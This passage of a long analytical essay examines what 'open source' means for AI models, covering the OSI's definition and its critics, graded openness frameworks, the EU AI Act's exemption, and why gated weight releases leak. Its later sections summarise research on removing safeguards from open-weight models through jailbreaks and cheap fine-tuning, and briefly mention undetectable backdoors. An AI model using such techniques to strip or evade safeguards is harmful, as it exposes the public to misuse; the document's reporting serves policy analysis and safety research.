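Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software projects, objected mainly that the public can't reproduce how these systems are built without the data. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (2024), he wrote that the OSI had seen no point in a definition that no existing system could meet, and had therefore favoured companies whose systems it would declare open source. He noted that the OSD came at least twelve years after industry had widely adopted free programs,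 while the OSI wrote its AI definition at the start of a boom. He wasn't sure that freely licensed data was the only acceptable answer, and expected the best minds to need at least a decade to settle the question. Until then, he wanted the OSI to call its text "recommendations".

Bruce Perens, who co-founded the OSI and wrote the original definition, thinks AI didn't need a new one. *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024) reports his view that the old definition applies to AI if the training data counts as the source code. He hadn't changed his mind when FOSS Force (2025) asked him again a year after the OSAID came out. The OSI had hoped to reduce openwashing, or passing off restricted products as open, and he pointed out that it still complained of the practice in its anniversary report.

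Perens also made a new argument that if an AI is to remember conversations, its users become contributors, and most of them would rather keep what they say private. This is less of a problem than he suggests, because an assistant can store a user's conversations in a separate file and look things up there without changing the weights. The model can be open source without anyone publishing that file. It becomes a problem if the developer trains the next model on those conversations.

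The critics are right that a description can't replace the data for someone studying a model. Suppose a hospital trains a model to find tumours, and one of its scanners, used mostly for very sick patients, prints a small mark on the images. The model may learn to look for the mark. A second hospital that follows the description but trains on its own scans will get a model without this fault, and will have no way of discovering it in the original. Giacomo Tesio, whose criticism of the drafts LWN covered, raised a similar worry about backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone could plant in a model without leaving detectable traces. The OSI lists checking for poisoned data among the benefits of its rules, but a developer can't describe examples that an attacker secretly added to the data.

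The OSI's case is better for modification, since fine-tuning needs no original data. Carrez argued that rebuilding models can't be a practical goal if only a handful of companies and governments can afford it. A reader replied under Brockmeier's article that people can rebuild small models on ordinary hardware, and that these are the models people learn from. The claim about a tiny niche also looks weaker than it did, because the OSI's report for 2025 describes new open datasets and models trained entirely on them as welcome developments. Some models could therefore now meet a definition that required the data.

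In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier proposed another name, "open weights", for models whose developers withhold some of the data. That would group models that meet the OSAID with models released with nothing but weights, even though the developers of OSAID-compliant models also publish training code and a full description of the data.

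In practice, the dispute affects only the few models whose developers publish everything except data they can't or won't share. None of the releases in Mozilla's review included the data recipe the OSI asks for, so they all fail both the lenient standard and the strict one. Many also have restrictive licences, and Chestek said there is no need to examine the details of the data in those cases.

Debian, the volunteer project whose guidelines became the basis of the OSD, had the same argument in 2025. It considered a proposal under which a model that met the OSAID could still fail Debian's guidelines. Under a rival proposal, a model could itself be the preferred form for modification. In the mailing list thread named after that rival proposal, *Proposal Alternative* (2025), the developer Aigars Mahinovs suggested that Debian simply endorse the OSAID.

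### Who decides

A yes-or-no label saves people work only if they agree on who decides whether it applies. According to Kuhn, the OSI never secured a trademark on "open source", so it can't stop Meta from using the words. Chestek said the OSI relies on the community to shame companies that misuse the term. This worked tolerably well for software, but Perens told FOSS Force that most AI vendors haven't accepted the OSI as an authority. Amanda Brock, who runs the British open technology group OpenUK, mentioned a report sponsored by Meta whose authors had written their own definitions of open source AI and open source software. She blames the OSAID for encouraging this and would define openness separately for software, data and models.

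Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licences, doubts that the OSI could have settled the meaning of open-source AI by publishing a definition. The OSI called its text the industry's "first" definition, and Mitchell (2024) observes that this suggests others will follow.

Two critics of the definition, Kuhn and the Red Hat lawyer Richard Fontana, ran for the OSI's board in 2025 on a platform of repealing it. LWN reports that they also wanted to drop a clause in the board agreement that required members to support the board's decisions publicly. Kuhn (2025) writes in *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results* that after voting closed, but before telling candidates who had won, the OSI gave them 47 hours to sign the agreement. According to a petition quoted by FOSS Force (2025), the OSI then left all votes for three candidates, including Kuhn and Fontana,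 out of the results it published. The OSI held no spring election in 2026 and asked a working group to review how it chooses its board. It explained that the board had always made the final appointments, according to LWN's *OSI pauses 2026 board election cycle*.

All this makes it harder for the OSI to present the OSAID as a shared standard, though it does not show that the definition is wrong. The OSI treats the text as provisional. When he left, Maffulli wrote in the OSI's *Keep changing* that it "must continue to evolve", and O'Brien promised to continue the work with community input. On 21 October 2026 the OSI held the first of a series of meetings on the definition's future. If a later version required developers to release the training data, some models would lose the label, and people who had relied on it would have to check again which models qualify. Kuhn predicted in 2024 that the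 OSI would find such a reversal nearly impossible.

### Why a gate leaks or breaks the definition

The university in the earlier example gives the weights of its medical model only to accredited hospitals. If it also gives them the code and an account of the data, can it call the model open source?

Under the OSD, a model can probably be open source even if its developer chooses who receives it. Perens explains in his *Analysis of the Open Source Definition* that the definition is a specification of what a licence may contain, not a licence itself. Its criteria concern the rights of people who have a copy, and don't oblige an author to give one to anybody in particular. If a programmer writes software for a single customer and hands over the source code under a free licence, the software is open source. The university could therefore put its model under Apache 2.0 and still choose who gets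 the first copies.

But criterion 1 lets each hospital pass the model on, and criterion 7 gives whoever receives it the same rights. Access stays restricted only as long as every recipient chooses to keep the model private.

To enforce the gate, the university has to restrict what the hospitals do with their copies. If the licence forbids them to pass on the model, it fails criterion 1. If it lets them pass the model only to other accredited hospitals, it fails criterion 5 because it excludes everyone else, and if each new hospital has to register with the university, it fails criterion 7 too. As worded, criterion 1 protects only software distributed as part of a larger collection, so the university might try to forbid posting the weights alone. A hospital could then bundle them with any small program and post both.

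The university might instead keep the free licence and ask each hospital to sign a separate confidentiality agreement. The OSI wrote criterion 7 to prevent this, and in its note on the criterion it gives non-disclosure agreements as an example of closing up software indirectly.

A softer arrangement comes closer to working. The university could let the hospitals publish the model but give the next version only to those that hadn't published the last one. This seems to comply with the wording of the OSD, but it would fail if a single hospital that didn't want the next version published the weights.

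A government could also restrict access to a model. If a law forbade hospitals to send the model abroad, the licence could mention the law without making it a licence term, and the model would still meet the OSD. The Chinese export ban announced in October 2026 could have this effect on some models. People abroad would then have every right under the licence but no lawful way to get a copy. The OSD does not cover this, because it governs only what authors put in their licences.

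The OSAID is stricter about gated access. It requires developers to make the system available "under terms and in a way" that grants the four freedoms, and the OSI's FAQ calls for an explicit statement that the weights are freely available to all. A university that turns applicants away can't honestly make that statement. It could argue that each hospital has all four freedoms once it has the files, but the definition requires that everyone have them, not just approved applicants.

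Binding access terms may also fail to stop the weights from spreading. If copyright doesn't cover weights, a ban on republication works only as a contract, and a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. The university could sue a hospital that posted the weights, but probably not the strangers who downloaded them.

The dilemma is least serious when the developer plans to lift the access restrictions. When OpenAI gave selected research organisations the larger versions of GPT-2 early, it was already moving towards publishing them, so a leak would only have made them public sooner. The dilemma is most serious for models that are too dangerous ever to publish, because a developer that must restrict access permanently can't use an open source licence.

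### Hosted models and banned uses

Users of a hosted model can't leak its files because they never get them. They also can't inspect, change or share the model, so it isn't open source. In 2023 Stallman dismissed both this arrangement and the alternative he usually saw, which was to publish weights under licences that restrict what people may use them for. Hosted fine-tuning doesn't make a model open source, since customers can alter it only as far as the provider permits. The locked OML model isn't open source either, because its users need the owner's permission. A hosted model can still be open source if other people can get the same weights elsewhere.

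Bans on harmful uses are the hardest test of this view, because most people share their aims. Programmers first tried such bans on ordinary software. In 2019 Coraline Ada Ehmke published the Hippocratic License, which forbids uses that violate human rights. Several other ethical licences appeared around then, and by February 2020 lawyers and academics were arguing about what Mitchell (2020), in *This Mess We're In*, called a mess. These licences fail criterion 6, however good their cause. Commercial licences have banned uses for other reasons. A commenter on Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* recalled that Java's licence for years excluded safety-critical applications, probably to limit the company's liability.

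AI developers have taken up the idea on a larger scale with Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). A RAIL licence lists forbidden uses, such as surveillance or crime prediction. According to the Responsible AI Licenses website, anyone who builds on the model must impose the same restrictions on users of the new version. The bans therefore apply to every copy, as the freedoms do under criterion 7.

The FSF called these licences nonfree and unethical in April 2026. It argued that they do nothing to give users the training inputs, settings and code they need, so companies can keep power over users while appearing responsible. It also argued that a restriction can prevent good uses. For instance, a ban on surveillance might bar a human rights group from using face recognition to identify soldiers filmed committing war crimes. The FSF would rather reduce injustice through public support for free software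 and strong copyleft.

Supporters of RAIL can point to openly licensed photographs, which people shared freely and others used to train face recognition. A guest author cited this case in *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, published on the Open Source Initiative's website, and asked whether responsible licensing should count as "a flavor of open". The all-or-nothing answer is that privacy law should deal with face recognition, but that does little for people in countries without such a law.

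They also answer the argument about friction. The position paper *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* proposes standard wording, so that developers would no longer each write their own restrictions. Users could then read the terms once, as they do with Apache 2.0. They would still have to judge whether their own project counted as, say, surveillance, and different courts might disagree. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), Mitchell also wondered whether the early RAIL terms were seriously meant for pursuing unethical users or mainly for expressing concern.

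Like other licence terms, these bans mainly constrain law-abiding organisations with legal departments, such as a police force that wants to predict crime. But people disagree about whether such uses are harmful, and a licence lets the developer decide for everyone who uses the model.

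## The view that openness has degrees, and where EU law draws its line

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) counts neither a model under a RAIL licence nor a hosted model as open source, although people can download, run and fine-tune only the first. People who think openness has degrees want a description that records this difference, so they assess how open each part of a release is.

In February 2024 Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held the Columbia Convening, a meeting on what "open" should mean for AI. More than 40 people from AI companies, non-profit labs and civil society groups attended. *Technical Readout* (Marda, 2024), a summary of the discussion, sorts existing proposals into three groups. Gradients, such as the seven-level IST scale, rank releases from less to more open. Scoring schemes give each release a mark, such as 7 out of 9. Under binary definitions,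 including the OSI's, a release either passes or fails.

### How the graded frameworks work

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), written after the meeting, maps everything a developer could open. The core of the map is data, code and weights, each of which divides further. The data includes text for the main training run, examples for fine-tuning, records of which answers people preferred, and questions for testing the finished model. A wider map covers a complete product such as a chatbot, which also needs hardware, hosting software and an interface. Licences, documentation and safeguards can apply to any item. A company can therefore build a closed product on an open model, for instance by adding a secret filter for harmful requests.

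It matters which parts of a model a developer releases, because different parts help different people. Spacing, punctuation and capital letters in a test question can noticeably change a language model's score, so a researcher who has the weights and the questions may fail to reproduce a published result unless the developer also releases the exact prompts. Some benefits need several parts at once, as in Marda's example of reproducible research, which might take code, data and weights.

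Basdevant and colleagues deliberately did not specify which parts of a model must be open for it to count as open source. That allowed co-authors Stefano Maffulli, who defended the OSI's threshold in Amsterdam the following year, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, to agree on the framework.

The Model Openness Framework (MOF), which a group at the Linux Foundation published in March 2024, names 15 components and sorts models into three classes by which of these the developer releases. Class III, "Open Model", covers what people need to use a model, mainly the architecture, the final weights and documentation. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, testing and running the model. Class I, "Open Science", requires everything, including the training data and copies of the weights saved during training. Each component must have an open licence suited to its type, and the developer lists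 the components and their licences in a standard file.

The classes build on one another, so a part from a higher class doesn't make up for a missing part from a lower one. A developer that published all its training data but kept its training code secret would stay in Class III. Basdevant and colleagues list the MOF among the binary approaches, which makes sense because each class is a pass-or-fail test.

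In 2023, Andreas Liesenfeld, Mark Dingemanse and a colleague at Radboud University started an openness index that instead marks a model as open, partly open or closed on each of 13 criteria. Some criteria cover what people can get, such as the source code, the weights and the human feedback data used to teach the model how to answer. Others cover documentation and the means of access. For the licence, the index refers to the OSI's approved list, so even this graded scheme relies on a yes-or-no judgement for one criterion.

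Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, also from 2023, has 100 indicators. Many cover the labour and computing power behind a model, its risks and where people use it, rather than what users may do with it. Developers of open-weight models scored better, largely because closed developers disclosed so little about data, labour and computing. EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, objected that such scores can turn transparency into a goal when it should be a tool for holding developers to account. A closed developer could in principle score well by publishing thorough reports, even if nobody outside the company could run its model.

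### Openwashing

Openwashing is advertising a model as open while withholding parts or freedoms that people expect an open model to include. A developer may do this to benefit from the good reputation of open source or to attract outside programmers. Since the EU's AI Act, it may also do this to seek the lighter duties that the law places on open models.

The Radboud index produced some of the earliest evidence that many chatbots presented as open by their makers were built on other companies' models and inherited training data that nobody had documented. Opening the part that a chatbot's maker added can't fix this, because the maker doesn't have the missing information either.

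In 2024 Liesenfeld and Dingemanse surveyed more than 45 text and image generators using 14 measures of openness. They found that developers used the term "open source" widely, but many of the models were "open weight" at best. Many companies had withheld information about their training and fine-tuning data, and the two researchers thought the companies were trying to avoid scientific and legal scrutiny. When volunteers tested the OSI's draft definition on real systems, OLMo and Pythia, two research models with published data, passed, but Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. Mozilla's 2026 review of open releases suggests that the gap between the "open source" label and the models' actual openness persists.

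There is good evidence that developers claim more openness than they deliver. The evidence about their motives is weaker, because they may withhold data to protect people's privacy or avoid copyright suits rather than to hide something. A false label misleads users whatever the motive, but only developers that are hiding something would need punishing. The others might publish more if the law made it safer.

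Some companies have become more careful with the term "open source." Meta promoted Llama as open source for years. In October 2026, it called Muse Spark Open "open-weight" in the title of the model's announcement, although the product's name still includes "Open."

### A score or a threshold

Defenders of the threshold worry that a scale helps companies openwash. If openness has degrees, nearly every release has some of it, and a company can advertise its model as open without saying how open it is. For example, the MOF gives the name "Open Model" to Class III, which a developer can reach without publishing any training code or data.

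Adding up points can also rank models in an order that doesn't suit every user. Suppose an index gives one point for each of 13 criteria. A university publishes everything about its model but licenses it only for non-commercial research, so the model scores 12, or 92 per cent. A company publishes its weights under Apache 2.0 with a model card and a few other parts, and scores 6, or 46 per cent. A startup building a product can use the company's model but not the university's, although the university's score is twice as high. The ranking does suit a scientist who wants to find out where a model's bias came from.

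Supporters of a graded scale reply that a single threshold hides differences that matter just as much. The company's model and a fully hosted model both fail the OSI's definition, yet the startup can build on only the first. A threshold also gives developers who can't pass it little reason to improve. A company whose lawyers will never let it describe its training data would still fail the OSI's definition if it published its training code, but it would move up a scale.

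Showing the separate marks instead of the total avoids much of this problem. In 2023 Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's director, proposed triangular badges that show how open a model's code, data and weights are. A reader can see from a badge that a model has open weights and closed data, which is hard to learn from a total of "46 per cent". But a company's lawyer still can't tell from the badge whether the company may use the model.

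The MOF comes closest to meeting the needs of both scientists and lawyers. A licence either permits commercial use or it doesn't, so the MOF treats licences as pass or fail and grades only which parts the developer has released. A model with a non-commercial licence gets no class, however much documentation comes with it. Its main remaining weakness is the name of the lowest class, because "open-weight" would describe most models in it better.

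### The exemption in the AI Act

A law can describe openness in degrees, but it still has to establish whether a developer owes a particular duty. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, from April 2021, didn't cover general-purpose models. According to inno3's *Open Source and AI*, negotiators hurriedly designed the exemptions for open models in late 2023, borrowing ideas from software licences.

Article 53(2) of the Act sets two conditions for the open-source exemption. The developer must release the model under a free and open source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The developer must also publish the parameters, including the weights, with information about the model's architecture and usage. The Act does not require training code or training data, so its test is much easier to meet than the OSI's. The exemption doesn't cover models that developers charge for,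 or models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable ones.

The exemption lifts three duties and leaves two in place:

| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | The same model if exempt | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
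| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

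In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says the exemption exists because free models help research and economic growth, and because their published parts already make them transparent. The copyright duties remain because a free release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data".

The same reasoning counts against part of the exemption. The documentation for the authorities must cover how the developer trained and tested the model and what the tests found. Published weights reveal no more about this than about the data. Someone with the weights can run new tests but can't reconstruct the old ones. Hacker called the exemption questionable for powerful models, and the Commission's own argument supports him on this point. The exemption does limited damage, since the models with the highest risks lose it anyway.

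The Act treats AI systems, meaning finished applications, separately from the models inside them. Article 2(12) excludes free and open source systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, involve a banned practice, or need to be labelled for users, as chatbots and image generators do. Inno3 calls this exclusion purely formal because the Act imposes no obligations on the remaining systems anyway. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) reaches the same conclusion. This is nearly right, but the Act did require everyone who provides an AI system to make sure their staff understood AI, and the exclusion spared providers of free and open source systems from that duty.

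### What a licence may restrict

The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. They are stricter about licences than the Act's short definition might suggest. If any one of the rights to access, use, modify or redistribute is missing, the developer loses the exemption. The Commission lists four kinds of terms that disqualify a licence:

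- limits to non-commercial or research use
- bans on passing on the model or its components
- extra licensing once a user passes a certain number of customers
- separate commercial licences for particular uses

Llama's licence contains the third of these. Under Meta's terms for Llama 3.1, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask Meta for a licence, which Meta may refuse. The clause affects only a handful of companies, all of them Meta's rivals or potential rivals. It doesn't apply to a startup that grows past 700 million users later. The Commission makes no allowance for how few companies a cap affects. The revenue limit in Muse Spark Open's licence poses a similar problem.

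Meta also requires products built on Llama 3.1 to display the words "Built with Llama", which resembles the credit that the Commission allows. Anyone who uses Llama to train another model and distributes that model must begin its name with "Llama", which goes further than credit. An acceptable use policy bans a long list of activities. Meta doesn't license some models that handle images, including those in the Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 families, to people and companies based in the EU. They can use somebody else's product that contains such a model, but have no right to build their own on it.

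Inno3 says the Act's thin definition invites openwashing, and names Llama and Mistral 7B-Instruct as models whose developers call them open while restricting their use. Llama doesn't qualify as open under the guidelines because of its user cap. Mistral 7B-Instruct is a poor example, because Mistral released it under Apache 2.0, which hardly restricts use, though it withheld the training data. Inno3 is right that the Act lets a developer count as open without publishing training data, and the guidelines didn't change that.

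Unlike the OSI, the Commission allows a licence to include "specific, safety-oriented terms" that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The restrictions must be proportionate and based on objective criteria that don't unfairly single out any group. A licence could presumably ban building biological weapons, but not use by the developer's competitors. Some RAIL licences could therefore qualify as open source under EU law, although they fail the OSI's criterion on fields of endeavour.

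This permission for safety terms is hard to reconcile with another paragraph of the guidelines, which requires that a licence allow use "without any restrictions" other than those on attribution and the terms for sharing copies. The two paragraphs are consistent only if the permission is an exception to the general rule. Cases will determine how wide the exception is. A ban on surveillance protects fundamental rights, but a regulator could find it disproportionate if it also hindered the human rights group in the Free Software Foundation's example.

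The Commission reads "access" as the right of anyone interested to get the model free of charge and without other restrictions, but it also accepts "user verification processes" as a safety measure if they don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. A developer could therefore ask people to prove who they are before downloading the model, but couldn't limit downloads to universities, because most interested people would have no way to qualify.

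The Commission also assumes that free and open source licensing is a use of copyright, but copyright may not cover weights at all. Osborne describes OpenMDW, a permissive licence meant to reduce the confusion by covering a model's weights, data, software and documentation in a single text. It can give permission for all the parts together, but it can't settle what copyright covers.

### Money and systemic risk

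The exclusion of paid models covers more than models sold for a price. The Commission also considers a model monetised if it is free for academics but not for businesses, or if users must buy support before it will work. The same applies if users can reach the model only on the developer's own website and have to pay or look at advertisements. Collecting personal data in exchange for a model also counts as monetisation, unless the developer uses the data only to keep the model secure and makes no money from it.

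A company can publish a model's weights, sell access to the same model on its own servers and keep the exemption, so long as nobody has to buy anything to use the weights. Hosting counts against the exemption when it is the only way to get the model, but the guidelines expressly allow optional paid services, including premium versions with more features. Inno3 is therefore too pessimistic, as a general rule, in concluding that a developer may lose the exemption by selling hosting, fine-tuning or an API for its model. Osborne points out, citing the Act's preamble, that uploading a model to a public site such as Hugging Face isn't monetisation either.

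Models with systemic risk lose all the relief, whatever their licence. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and in February 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI counted 25 of them, according to Osborne. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission and can argue that its model is less dangerous than expected for that much compute. But the Commission won't count the model's safeguards in its favour. This rule is sensible, especially for open-weight models, because their safeguards are easy to remove. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

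A person who alters another developer's model can also take on a developer's duties if the change significantly affects the model's capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough test is whether the alteration used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less. The researchers who stripped Llama 2 of its safeguards spent less than $200, which buys about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP at the chip price and speed assumed for Harris's cost criterion. The smallest model that the Commission would normally treat as general-purpose took 10^23 FLOP to train, and a third of that is more than 200 times what $200 buys. So a hobbyist who publishes an "uncensored" version of a free model would rarely take on those duties, although the guidelines call the one-third test only indicative.

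### How developers have responded

Most people who share models seem to give the Act little thought. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched all public models, datasets and applications created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible. Of more than 4.2 million description pages, only 1,394 mentioned the Act in a relevant way. On model pages, about 94 per cent of the mentions were statements about compliance or responsibility. These were usually a sentence or a short paragraph, and some simply told users that they were responsible for obeying the law.

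Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that part of the silence comes from developers who wrongly think that publishing on Hugging Face is enough to earn the exemption, which also requires a suitable licence and published information about the model. An earlier study they cite found that only 37.8 per cent of the models there declared a licence in a form that software can read. If a model has no licence, other people have no clear permission to use it, and it can't meet the EU's test.

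The silence doesn't show that millions of developers are breaking the law, though. Much of what people upload is too small or too specialised to count as a general-purpose model, and a developer can follow a rule without mentioning it. It is more telling that one page's owner wrongly claimed that the Act excludes models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. That threshold isn't in the Act but in the Commission's non-binding guidelines, where it is only indicative.

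### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mainly to give companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems. The regulation leaves Articles 53 and 54 unchanged, so the open source exemption has the same conditions and lifts the same duties. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the duties on general-purpose models weren't suspended or delayed. The amendments also replaced the duty to train staff with a weaker duty to support their learning, so the exclusion for free systems now relieves companies of even less.

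The change that matters most to open developers is a pair of new bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They apply even to systems released under a free licence, because the Act's exclusion for free systems does not extend to banned practices. The bans cover systems built to make such images, as well as systems that foreseeably produce them "without requiring significant technical modification" and lack reasonable safeguards.

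How this applies to an open image generator depends on what counts as a significant modification. If someone has to retrain the model to get round its safeguards, the developer can argue that the modification was significant. But retraining may take only an evening with a free program, and a regulator might conclude that this isn't significant. According to the amending law's preamble, what a developer can reasonably do after misuse depends on how it distributed the system, for example through an open source release. That should help developers who release open weights, because they can fix only their next version.

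### Five releases under three tests

The table applies the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), the MOF and the EU's exemption to five releases. The gated download is an invented case with the same parts and licences as OLMo, so any difference between the two rows comes from the gate.

| Release | OSAID | Model Openness Framework | EU exemption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo: weights, training data, code and training records | Passes | Class I, if the licence on every part qualifies | Yes |
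| gpt-oss: weights under Apache 2.0 | Fails: no training code or full account of the data | Class III at best | Probably yes |
| Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights | Fails: restrictive licence, parts missing | No class: restrictive licence | No: user cap and systemic risk |
| Gated download: OLMo's parts, for anyone who passes an identity check | Doubtful | Probably Class I | Yes, if the check is fair and serves only security |
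| Hosted model, such as Claude | Fails | No class | No |

All three tests reject the hosted model because nobody outside the company gets the weights. Basdevant and colleagues focus on models that people can at least download, so even their framework, which treats openness as a matter of degree, barely covers it.

They all reject Llama too, but their reasons differ, and so do Meta's options for addressing them. The version with 405 billion weights is well over the EU's line for systemic risk, so dropping the user cap wouldn't earn it the exemption. The version with 8 billion weights is far below the line, so a free licence would be enough under EU law. Neither version would satisfy the OSI without the training code and a description of the data. Both would still get some credit on the Radboud index for the weights and documentation that Meta publishes, which helps someone comparing Llama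 with Claude.

The three tests differ most on gpt-oss. The OSI requires that people be able to study and modify the whole system, but OpenAI withheld the training code and most of the information about the data. The model meets the EU's test because people have the legal freedoms and the finished model. OpenAI said that the larger version took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, which is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the same assumed chip speed, under a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Under the MOF, the model falls into the lowest class if its documentation is complete enough, which seems the most informative of the three results.

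Comparing gpt-oss with OLMo also shows a flaw in the EU's approach. Both developers get the same relief, though the Allen Institute for AI published its full datasets and more than 500 intermediate versions of its first OLMo models. It probably took on more legal risk, because copyright holders can search a published dataset for their work but can learn much less from a summary. The EU's exemption rewards a free licence, but the only data disclosure it requires is the summary that every developer owes. The EU could encourage more transparency by giving further relief to developers who publish their data.

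If OpenAI had released gpt-oss under a RAIL licence, the licence would have failed both the OSI's and the MOF's standards. The EU might have accepted it if the banned uses were dangerous enough.

The tests disagree about the identity check for a different reason. The MOF's classes depend on a model's parts and their licences, so a check probably wouldn't change OLMo's class. For the OSI, a check that can end in refusal looks a lot like a requirement to ask permission. The Commission accepts the check as a safety measure but requires that everyone who receives the model be free to pass it on, so people could get it without being checked, as with the hospitals' medical model.

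## Whether a gate can hold once others have the weights

The European Commission would let a developer check people's identity before they download a model, but the check doesn't cover copies that those people pass on. A developer that offers partial access through hosted fine-tuning or a sandbox keeps control of the model because the weights stay on its servers. With a gated download, its control depends on every recipient keeping the files private.

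### Why nobody can take weights back

Weights are a file, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. If a developer deletes its download page, the copies on other websites, company servers and home computers remain. People can also share files through BitTorrent, where downloaders send each other pieces of a file, so there is no central server to shut down. A site such as Hugging Face can recognise exact copies of a banned file, but a fine-tuned version no longer matches.

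The developer can't correct the copies others already have, either. It can publish a better version, but the people it is worried about will keep the old one.

The developer also can't see what others do with a model once they have its weights. Anthropic caught people using Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons and used what it found to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News. If those people had run a downloaded model on their own computers, no company would have seen their requests or learned from them.

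The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities "creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". How long the risk lasts depends on the capability. A model that finds flaws in this year's software becomes less useful to attackers as people fix the flaws and update their computers. Help with making a pathogen could stay dangerous for much longer.

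### Whether safeguards can survive the download

Anyone who holds a model's weights can train its safeguards out, and can run it without the filters that protect a hosted model.

In 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai. It found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals, better than other Chinese open-weight models. But CAISI added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust those are.

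Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of recent open-weight models on cyber attacks.

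The most encouraging result on lasting safeguards comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which removed text about biological threats from the data before training its models, so that an attacker would have no such knowledge to uncover. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and resisted it more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. They could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so connecting such a model to a search engine would undo part of the protection.

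Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant, but finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as writing or repairing the program.

Safeguards added after training have done worse. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested published defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes in the attacker's training set-up could defeat them. They also warned that defences are easy to overestimate, since a developer can only test the attacks it thinks of. AISI judged in 2026 that no current approach guarantees safety, although several together could meaningfully reduce the risk. A developer that gives out weights today therefore has to assume that some recipients will have the model without its safeguards.

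### LLaMA and the leaks since

Meta announced the first LLaMA models on 24 February 2023, in four sizes of up to 65 billion weights, under a licence for non-commercial research. Academics, government bodies and laboratories could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the forum 4chan. Another person then jokingly proposed adding the link to Meta's own GitHub page for the model.

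Meta told reporters that some people had tried to get around the approval process, and it continued to approve researchers. Within days, programmers had a compressed LLaMA running on ordinary laptops. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its terms, including most businesses. The approval policy for the Llama family had lasted less than five months, and had effectively restricted access for only about a week.

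The size of the group made a leak likely. Meta said that by July it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first model. If each of *n* recipients leaks the weights with probability *p*, independently of the others, the gate holds with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, a gate around 20 laboratories holds with probability 0.98, but a gate around 1,000 researchers holds with probability 0.37. Real recipients aren't equally careful, and the weights may be stolen from any of them, but the formula shows why a gate that admits enough people to satisfy most researchers is so hard to maintain. Security rules like those in *Beyond the Binary* would lower *p*, but they would exclude applicants who can't afford to comply.

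A smaller group can leak too. In January 2024 an unfamiliar model called "miqu" appeared on Hugging Face and did surprisingly well in users' tests. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, explained that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old Mistral model. Mistral didn't demand its removal, and Mensch suggested only that the person who posted it might consider giving credit.

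The gate on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them, seems to have held. Google DeepMind published the model's code in November 2024 and sends the weights to academics who apply, on terms that forbid passing them on. No leak has been widely reported. But that same month a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, a model of similar accuracy, under a licence that allows commercial use. DeepMind's gate mainly kept out companies, which could now use Boltz-1 instead.

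### What a licence can do afterwards

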